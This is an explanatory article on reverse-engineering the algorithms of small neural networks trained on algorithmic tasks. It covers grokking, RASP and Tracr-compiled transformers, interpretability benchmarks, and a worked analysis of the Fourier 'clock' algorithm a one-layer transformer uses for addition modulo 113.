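# Reverse-engineered algorithms in neural networks trained on algorithmic tasks

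## What it means to recover a network's algorithm

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Its coefficients, called weights, are set by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the outputs are right. Nobody designs the method the trained network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that works backwards from the weights to that method, stated so that a person could carry it out with pencil and paper. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide such an explanation into two parts, the algorithm and a mapping that specifies where in the network each step takes place. The mapping matters because many algorithms give the same answers, so correct sums alone do not show that a network adds by a particular algorithm.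 Its internal quantities must also follow that algorithm's steps.

### Why researchers use algorithmic tasks

Much of this work concerns algorithmic tasks, in which an exact rule fixes the correct output, such as adding modulo a number, composing permutations, sorting a list or matching brackets. Nobody can state such a rule for photographs or ordinary prose. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, argue that the lack of a rule hinders interpretation from the start, because a researcher needs some account of a computation before asking whether a network implements it. For arithmetic, a researcher can write down the candidate algorithms beforehand and then look inside the network for their intermediate results.

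The inputs are also few enough that researchers can test a small network on all of them and measure its accuracy exactly, rather than estimate it from a sample. Addition modulo 113 (the remainder when the sum is divided by 113), for example, has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) set out a format that later studies adopted. They wrote an operation as a table with a row for each a, a column for each b and the result in each cell, then trained a network on part of the table and hid the rest. Each element has its own arbitrary symbol, so the network receives no digits and no hint that 5 is next to 6. It has to infer the structure of the numbers from the equations in which they appear, much like filling in a sudoku. For a prime p, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is the same task for the network as adding numbers modulo p − 1, because renaming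 the symbols turns one table into the other.

Another argument for studying small networks is that anyone who hopes to fully understand a language model with billions of parameters should first find it easy to understand a network with a few hundred. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, makes this argument in *AlgZoo*, a post describing a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that it released in January 2026.

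### From token to logit

Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and a single layer is enough for many algorithmic tasks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network takes three tokens as input: a, b and an equals sign. A matrix converts each token into its embedding, a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which later parts of the network add their results.

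Next, four attention heads run in parallel. Each head scores how well the vector at the equals sign matches the vector at each position, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. It then passes the average through further matrices and adds the result to the stream at the equals sign. Information moves between positions only in this step, so anything the network computes from a and b together depends on it.

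The last stage works at the equals sign alone. Each of 512 MLP neurons (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron) takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers and applies a nonlinearity, the rectifier ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. An output matrix carries the neurons' values back into the stream. A final matrix converts the stream into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score is the network's prediction. If x is the vector after attention, the whole stage is

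logits = W_U · (x + W_out · ReLU(W_in · x)),

where the W's are matrices of trained weights. Since W_U and W_out follow each other with no nonlinearity between them, a researcher can multiply them together and read directly how much each neuron pushes each answer up or down.

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from one item to the next. In the simplest version, it multiplies the old state by one matrix and the new item by another, adds the results, and applies ReLU to get the new state. After the last item, a third matrix turns the state into logits.

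### Memorising, generalising and grokking

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Researchers randomly split the possible questions into a training set and a test set. They train only on the first and use the second to check whether the network has learned the rule or only memorised answers. Many also use weight decay, which penalises large weights by steadily pulling every weight towards zero.

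Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, demonstrated the effect on a task with an obvious right solution. Their network received thirty random 0s and 1s and had to output whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. It first memorised its 1,200 training sequences, using large weights spread over all thirty digits. Weight decay then gradually removed the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits. Test accuracy rose sharply when the last of these weights disappeared, even though most of the weights had been changing smoothly throughout.

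Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. In the best-known example, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little progress before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right.

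The delay depends on the set-up. Pearce and colleagues found that with too little weight decay, their network only memorised. With more it grokked, with more still its training and test loss fell together, and with too much it did not learn at all. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. It is less clear how far grokking depends on weight decay. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation, yet the million-step run on division used none.

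Grokking shows that a network with a perfect score on its training set may have only memorised the answers, like a lookup table. It is also useful to researchers trying to recover an algorithm, because one training run can produce a network that memorises and, later, one that generalises, which they can compare with the architecture and data unchanged.

### An algorithm read from weights

The larger of two numbers makes the smallest useful example. Take one neuron that computes ReLU(b − a), and add a to its output. If b is larger, the neuron gives b − a and the total is b. If a is larger, the neuron gives zero and the total is a. So

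ReLU(b − a) + a = max(a, b).

The maximum of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), so a network whose output depends only on its hidden neurons needs a way to pass a through them. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses the identity a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), which brings the total to three neurons in one hidden layer. With a = −4 and b = −7, the neurons ReLU(b − a), ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) give 0, 0 and 4. The output weights are +1, +1 and −1, so the network outputs −4, the correct maximum. Someone with only these weights could recover the rule and prove it for every pair of real numbers without running any tests.

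The same function has other implementations. The maximum of a and b also equals their average plus half the distance between them, and ReLU neurons can compute that just as exactly, with different weights and intermediate values. No input-output test could distinguish the two networks.

Trained weights are seldom so clean, though the identity does turn up in them. ARC examined a recurrent network with sixteen neurons that had learned to locate the second-largest of ten numbers. After a harmless rescaling, two of its neurons, here u and v, follow approximately these updates when a new number x arrives:

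new u = ReLU(u + v), new v = ReLU(x − u − v).

Two of the neurons, u and v, keep a running maximum of the inputs, with a floor of zero if every input is negative. u holds the previous maximum and v holds the amount, if any, by which the latest input exceeds it, so their sum is the current maximum. If both start at zero and the inputs are 3, 5 and 2, the pair (u, v) becomes (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0), and the sum is 3, then 5, then 5. ARC interpreted three more neurons in this way. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC counts this network, which has 432 parameters, among those it has failed to understand fully. The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

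### What counts as evidence

When researchers can't read the weights off like this, they rely on less direct evidence, which varies a good deal in strength. They usually notice regular structure in the weights first. If a network's embeddings of 0 to 112 rise and fall in a neat wave, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the wave may still contribute little to generalisation. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network that began to generalise, went back to memorising, and had periodic embeddings while it memorised.

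A probe is a simple model, often linear, that researchers fit to a network's activations (the internal numbers it computes for a given input) to read some quantity from them. A successful probe shows that the quantity is present, but not that the network uses it. An experiment by Darade and Thorat separates the two unusually well. They trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, with D giving the digit's position. For N = 255 and B = 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The textbook method is to compute B to the power D, divide N by it, drop the fraction and reduce the result modulo B. Over three training runs, the networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B absent from the training data.

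At the position of the token for D, a linear probe recovered the power of B perfectly and the quotient almost perfectly, suggesting that the networks followed the textbook method. The probe's R² for the quotient was 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.50 for a linear fit to N, B and D themselves. But some of these quantities were nearly as easy to read from the same networks before training, when the weights were random, which is reason for caution even before any causal test.

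Ablation, the removal or replacement of part of a computation, tests whether the output depends on that part. Darade and Thorat blocked the positions that produce the answer from attending to the token for D. Accuracy fell to 32% when they did this in all ten layers but stayed at 99.75% when they did it only in the last six, although the quotient was easy to read in those layers too. Such experiments give evidence about what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls necessity: a part is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. But removing a part may put the network in a state that no real input produces, so a fall in accuracy can come from general damage.

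Activation patching avoids some of this. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an internal activation from one run into the other. If the answer follows the copied activation, that activation controls the answer, and the review treats this as a test of sufficiency. Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions read from the token for D with the corresponding values from a second prompt. When the second prompt differed only in N, or only in B, no answer changed. When it differed in D, 99.84% of the answers switched to those of the second prompt. A quotient would also depend on N and B, so the answer positions must have been reading D from that token rather than a quotient. Darade and Thorat leave open whether the networks compute a quotient later, at the answer positions themselves.

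In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to describe the general mistake. The ladder's rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual (what the same input would have produced if something inside the network had been different), and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. A probe yields an association. Ablation and patching are interventions, and they justify claims about the interventions and inputs tested. They do not establish that a part is the only mechanism or that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

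More than one explanation of a network can pass a causal test perfectly. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its subnetworks. Many of these computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single subnetwork could be interpreted in several consistent ways. Two candidate algorithms each passed a strict patching test without error at more than one place in the network. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail, and a task with thousands of inputs would presumably be a harder test.

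Replacing a component with its formula is a stricter test of an explanation, because the formula has to produce the right number on every input. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in their modular-addition network with short trigonometric formulas; the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. However, they left the other 79 neurons unchanged, and this kind of test measures only average performance.

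A compact proof is a short formal proof that a particular trained network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Knowledge of the network's mechanism makes the proof short. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this worst-case approach to an ablation in which everything unexplained takes its most harmful value. The proof has to be short to show understanding, because running the network on every possible input also proves its accuracy but requires no understanding. A weak guarantee is hard to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but accompanied by small errors that nobody knows how to bound together.

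Researchers have tried to close these gaps in different ways. Some write a program first and convert it into transformer weights, so they know the network's algorithm in advance. Others trace the computation of a single trained network as far as they can, or compare many networks trained on the same task to see whether they all learned the same method. Some use mathematics to derive the weights a task requires, or to prove guarantees about the weights that training produced. Researchers also track training to see when a mechanism forms and what it displaces. Others study pretrained language models, which learned arithmetic while learning to predict text, to check whether the algorithms of small networks occur elsewhere.

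## Transformers built from known programs

When a network is built from a known program, researchers already know its algorithm and can check an interpretability method's results against it.

### A programming language for transformers

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) so that people could describe a transformer's computation without using matrices. A program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new sequences of the same length from them.

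It does this with three basic operations. An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For instance, testing whether each letter is an x turns xabxx into 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Select takes two sequences and a condition. For each position in one sequence, it marks the positions in the other that satisfy the condition, and the result corresponds to an attention pattern. Aggregate then averages a sequence over the marked positions, like an attention head that weights them equally.

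Three lines are enough to compute the fraction of letters so far that equal x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input xabxx, each position counts its own letter as well as the earlier ones, because the program's condition is "less than or equal".

| Position | Letter | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
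| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Another operation, selector_width, counts how many positions each position selects. If each letter of "hello" selects the letters equal to it, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program for a task therefore gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads the task needs.

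A RASP program shows one way a transformer can do a task, but training may find another. Weiss and colleagues tested this on a task they call double-histogram, which is to count, for each letter, how many distinct letters occur as often as it does. They wrote a program, then trained a two-layer transformer on the correct answers and penalised it when its attention differed from the program's. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns that closely resembled the program's. With that much guidance, the result mainly shows that a transformer can learn the program. They also report that training without such guidance occasionally arrives at the RASP solution.

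### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. It first represents the program as a graph with one node for each operation, and lists the values each variable can take. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. It then translates each node into a transformer component, places the components in layers so that each runs after those it depends on, and fills in the weight matrices.

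Every variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, which stays the same throughout the network and is at right angles to all the others. A categorical variable, such as the current letter, has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for its actual value and 0 in the rest (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable has one dimension, which holds the number.

Tracr turns each selection in the program into an attention head. One matrix in the head gives high scores to the pairs of positions that satisfy the selection's condition, and another copies the average of the selected values into the dimensions of the new variable. Elementwise functions become MLP layers, which act as lookup tables for categorical inputs and approximate numerical functions with straight line segments. Tracr also adds a marker at the start of the input, which a head attends to when the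 program selects nothing.

The compiled fraction program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the letters, the positions and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. For the string above, the first MLP layer would write 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into the is_x dimension, and the attention head after it would write the five fractions into the frac_prevs dimension.

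### What happens to the separate subspaces

Trained networks seldom keep their variables so separate. Many researchers think these networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues used compiled networks to study superposition by putting a single trainable matrix between the residual stream and everything that reads from it or writes to it, which forced the stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all the other weights and trained the matrix to make the compressed network match the original's answers and the output of each of its layers.

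The fraction program worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, but got worse with fewer than 6. Lindner and colleagues knew what every original dimension meant, so they could see what the matrix had done with each. In a version with 8 dimensions, the most important variables (the input letter x, is_x and frac_prevs) mostly kept their own dimensions. The matrix removed the letters a, b and c, which the task does not need, and mapped the positions to overlapping directions. The input letter x and is_x also partly overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information.

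A second program sorts distinct numbers by counting, for each one, how many numbers are no larger than it. For 30, 10, 20 the counts are 3, 1, 2, which are their positions in sorted order. A second attention layer then moves the numbers to those positions. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 means the same direction). The compiled network had stored each target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed one apparently stored it as a single number. Gradient descent changed the representation even though Lindner and colleagues had trained the compressed network to copy every layer, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce anything like Tracr's layout.

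### Training networks that convert to code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) use training to find the program but restrict the network so that they can always read the program afterwards. As in Tracr, each variable has its own place in the residual stream. Some attention heads read one variable at the current position, use a table to look up the single value to match elsewhere, and attend only to the nearest match. Other heads count matches, and the MLP layers are lookup tables with two inputs.

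Choices like these are all-or-nothing, so gradient descent can't adjust them in small steps. Friedman and colleagues instead trained a probability for each option and gradually sharpened the probabilities until only one option remained. They then automatically converted the final network into a Python program that behaves the same way.

On a small in-context learning task, the method recovered a known mechanism. The network received a sequence of alternating letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a, and had to predict the number that had followed the final letter earlier in the sequence. Its first attention head copied the preceding token to each position, and its second selected a number preceded by the same letter as the final one. The network made no errors on the test set.

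The learned programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven standard RASP tasks, with inputs of up to 8 tokens (16 for the bracket tasks). They were larger than a person would write. Weiss and colleagues' programs for sorting and reversing need two layers and one head, while the best learned versions used three layers with eight heads each. Even a smaller learned sorting program took about 300 lines of Python, not counting its final scoring weights. It used several rules of thumb. For example, one head checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones.

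The restrictions also reduce accuracy. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks, and in the hardest setting, with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the gap exceeded 50%. Friedman and colleagues mostly attribute this to training, since for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand within the same restrictions. The restricted network did better, however, at finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5 for a standard transformer.

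Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained such programs and found that the usual score overstates their performance. It counts correct output tokens, so an answer with one wrong token still gets most of the credit. They also measured how often the whole answer was right.

| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues (%) | Tokens correct, Lee and colleagues (%) | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues (%) |
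|---|---|---|---|
| Count each letter | 100.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| One bracket type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Two bracket types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double-histogram | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Rank by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | – | 75.12 | 2.73 |

The counting program in the first row had a perfect score, but it answered six when given seven copies of the number 4. Lee and colleagues found the cause in its code. The program counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had seven as its answer. When they added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, all five answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols.

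Lee and colleagues could not always recover the algorithm from readable code. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the ranking program should output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. At the second output position, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 before the program's count of the 4s was included, at 15.894 to 15.797. The count was correct, but it lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445. Lee and colleagues can explain this error to three decimal places, but they do not claim to have recovered the program's full ranking method.

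The sharpening step can also greatly reduce accuracy. Partway through one training run on addition, the network got 90.50% of whole answers right with its choices still soft, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16%.

### Grading interpretability methods

TracrBench is a collection of 121 RASP programs and the transformers compiled from them, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) hoped to have language models write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, and they wrote the remaining programs in the collection by hand.

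They recommend using the collection to test methods but advise against using it to develop them. A method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, whose weights are far simpler and mostly zero. But a method tuned on compiled networks might depend on that simplicity and fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues likewise call such tests a "minimum bar". Failing is strong evidence against a method, while passing shows only that it can find the algorithm in this kind of network. Compiled networks also provide no evidence about what training produces, since a person chose the algorithm and the compiler determined the layout.

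In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test harder while still knowing the correct circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task. They trained new transformers to follow the circuits of compiled ones. First they assigned each component of the compiled network to a component of the new one. During training, they applied activation patching to matching components of both networks and penalised the new network if its output differed from the compiled network's.

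Components with no assigned role could still influence the answer, so they also patched those components and penalised any change in the output. The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's are. InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 of them with circuits from RASP programs.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these transformers to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which patches connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison of the two on circuits that people had found by hand was inconclusive. ACDC did not differ significantly from a variant of edge attribution patching that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. The ranking may partly reflect the networks' unusually small gradients, which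 handicap some of the methods. The gradients may be small because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they matched the intended circuit perfectly.

The networks are also small, each does only one task, and training sometimes fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) drew on 30 more programs to extend the benchmark but was left with eight, because 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to language models that write explanations, using 84 circuits with 163 components whose roles are known.

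### Recovering code and comparing algorithms

Because a compiler can produce examples in bulk, a network can be trained to reverse the compilation. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to read the weights and write the program. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. Some of the differences were harmless. In one case, the decompiler replaced an absolute value with a function that turns negative numbers into zero, but both give the same result because the input was a count, which is never negative.

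This decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and it has only been used on the sparse weights that Tracr produces. *Inverse Tracr* proposes a similar approach as a step towards decompiling any transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) decompiles transformers trained in the ordinary way, and discusses the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on the tasks that have short programs.

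Known programs can also be used to test whether a method can distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different algorithms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) runs this test on two compiled programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One checks the pair with a single rule, and the other checks each letter separately and combines the results. For each program, the method singled out the compiler's own features over 500 random candidates. At the components that produce the final output, however, all 500 random pairs of features did as well as the compiler's.

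Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, for example by changing parts that have no effect on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. Their score, called congruity, is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, as expected by chance.

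To calibrate the score, they wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two detect duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate. Networks that shared a program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The calibration assumes that the variants kept the algorithms they started with.

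Sun and Toneva then applied the score to two families of pretrained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. But those circuits are themselves the result of interpretation, so Sun and Toneva had no compiled program to check the score against.

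## Modular addition: one trained network taken apart

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network was not built from a known program, so they had to find its algorithm in the weights and check their reading without a known answer. In an earlier account of the same network, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) stress that they neither predicted the algorithm nor steered training towards it.

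The training set held 30% of all possible pairs, or about 3,830. Each of the 40,000 training steps used the whole training set, with weight decay throughout. The network soon fitted every training pair, but took around 10,000 steps to learn to answer new ones. Its final loss on the test pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it gave the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in four million.

### Addition as rotation

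If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, a and b can be added modulo 113 by starting at a's angle and turning by b's. A full turn leads back to the start, so any sum of 113 or more is reduced by 113. Nanda and colleagues call this method Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the Clock algorithm.

The numbers can also go round the circle more than once. At frequency k, the number a has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and counting from 0 to 113 takes k full turns. Each number still has its own point because 113 is prime. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosines, which leaves 56 different frequencies. This network uses five, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

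For each key frequency w, the embedding matrix converts a and b into the coordinates of their points on a circle, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number has its own token, so the matrix can store the 113 values of each wave instead of computing them.

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two points into the point for the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

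This is the hard step for a network, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

Finally, the output matrices compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights and compute this step as a weighted sum. The result is 1 when c is the correct answer and less than 1 for every other c. The network adds these cosines over its key frequencies to get the logit for c.

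### A worked example modulo 7

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each number lies 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). The two identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975.

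The point (−0.223, 0.975) is at 102.9°, the angle for the number 2. To score a candidate c, the network multiplies this point's coordinates by the matching coordinates of the point for c and adds the products. For c = 2, this gives 1. For c = 3, at (−0.901, 0.434), it gives 0.200 + 0.423, or about 0.62. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates at each of the three frequencies that exist modulo 7.

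| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score nearly as high. They score much lower at the other two frequencies. Every wrong answer gets the same three scores in some order, so each wrong answer totals −0.5, while the right answer totals 3.

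### Why one frequency is too weak

With 113 numbers on the circle, the points are much closer together. At any single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.9985, a margin of about 0.0015. The frequency only affects which wrong answers these are. At frequency 14, they are the ones 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113.

A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that depend on the differences between the logits. If the right answer's logit leads a wrong answer's by 15, the wrong answer is about three ten-millionths as likely. To get that lead over every wrong answer with one frequency, the network would have to multiply its cosine by roughly 9,700. Weight decay penalizes the large weights this would require. Pearce and colleagues found the same kind of solution in a network with 24 neurons that adds modulo 67. They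 say it uses several frequencies because doing so lowers the loss without larger weights.

Combining frequencies helps because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one differ from one frequency to another. An answer 8 away from the correct one scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer 16 away scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but only about −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five key frequencies had equal strength, the correct answer would total 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, the one 16 away, would total 2.59. The lead would then be 2.41, so multiplying each cosine by about 6 would produce the lead of 15.

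### Waves in the weights

The first sign of this algorithm was that nearly everything in the network varied periodically with the inputs. A discrete Fourier transform measures this periodicity by rewriting a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 cosines and 56 sines, each with its own strength. A list of random numbers would contain all these waves at broadly similar strengths. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding matrix, they found only six frequencies with substantial strength. Later parts of the network use five of them.

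They found the same sparseness in the network's outputs, the logits. These depend on both a and b, so their transform consists of products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Only 20 of the 12,769 possible products were large, and these were the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies.

The matrix that maps the neurons' activations to the logits gives evidence of how the network gets its answers, which regularity alone does not show. It has 113 rows and 512 columns, so the neurons could influence the logits in up to 113 independent ways. Nanda and colleagues closely approximated the matrix using only ten, a cosine and a sine over the candidate answers c for each of five key frequencies. The error was below 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

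Each of the ten corresponds to one weighted sum of the 512 neurons. If the network follows the algorithm, those sums must equal cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), up to a constant factor. A single term of this form accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each sum. The coefficients also had the pattern the identities require. For the cosine at frequency 14, the weights on cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) were 44.6 and −43.6, almost equal and opposite.

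If the network uses the whole algorithm, its logits should be a weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). This formula has only five adjustable coefficients, but it explained 95% of the variance across more than 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c.

### Inside single neurons

Nanda and colleagues also fitted each neuron separately, using a constant, the sines and cosines of a and b at one key frequency, and the products of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), this formula explained more than 85% of the variance. The output weights matched this grouping of neurons by frequency. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency.

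Nanda and Lieberum write out the formula for one neuron, whose frequency is 42. With w = 2π·42/113, its activation is approximately

109 − 39(cos wa + cos wb) − 76(sin wa + sin wb) + 36(cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb) − 10 cos wa cos wb + 38 sin wa sin wb.

The addition formulas turn the last three terms into

36 sin(w(a+b)) − 24 cos(w(a+b)) + 14 cos(w(a−b)).

So this neuron carries the sum, but mixed with waves in a alone, waves in b alone and a wave in their difference, none of which the algorithm needs. Nanda and Lieberum found that in the logits, which are weighted sums of all the neurons' outputs, the waves in a single input cancel and almost nothing remains except waves in a + b. The algorithm is therefore much easier to see in the logits than in any one neuron.

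### Removing and replacing parts

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by changing the network and measuring the loss again. Random guessing among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Limit the neurons' effect to the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
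| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without the ten directions (fifth row), the network does worse than guessing, so it has no backup method. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

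The skip connection, which carries the residual stream past the MLP, mattered little. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, nearly four times the original, but the network still answered every question correctly. Setting the attention heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3.

### Why the loss falls

Several of these changes improve the network, although most ablations do damage. Keeping only the waves in a + b cuts the loss by 77%, and keeping only the key frequencies in the logits cuts it by 70%.

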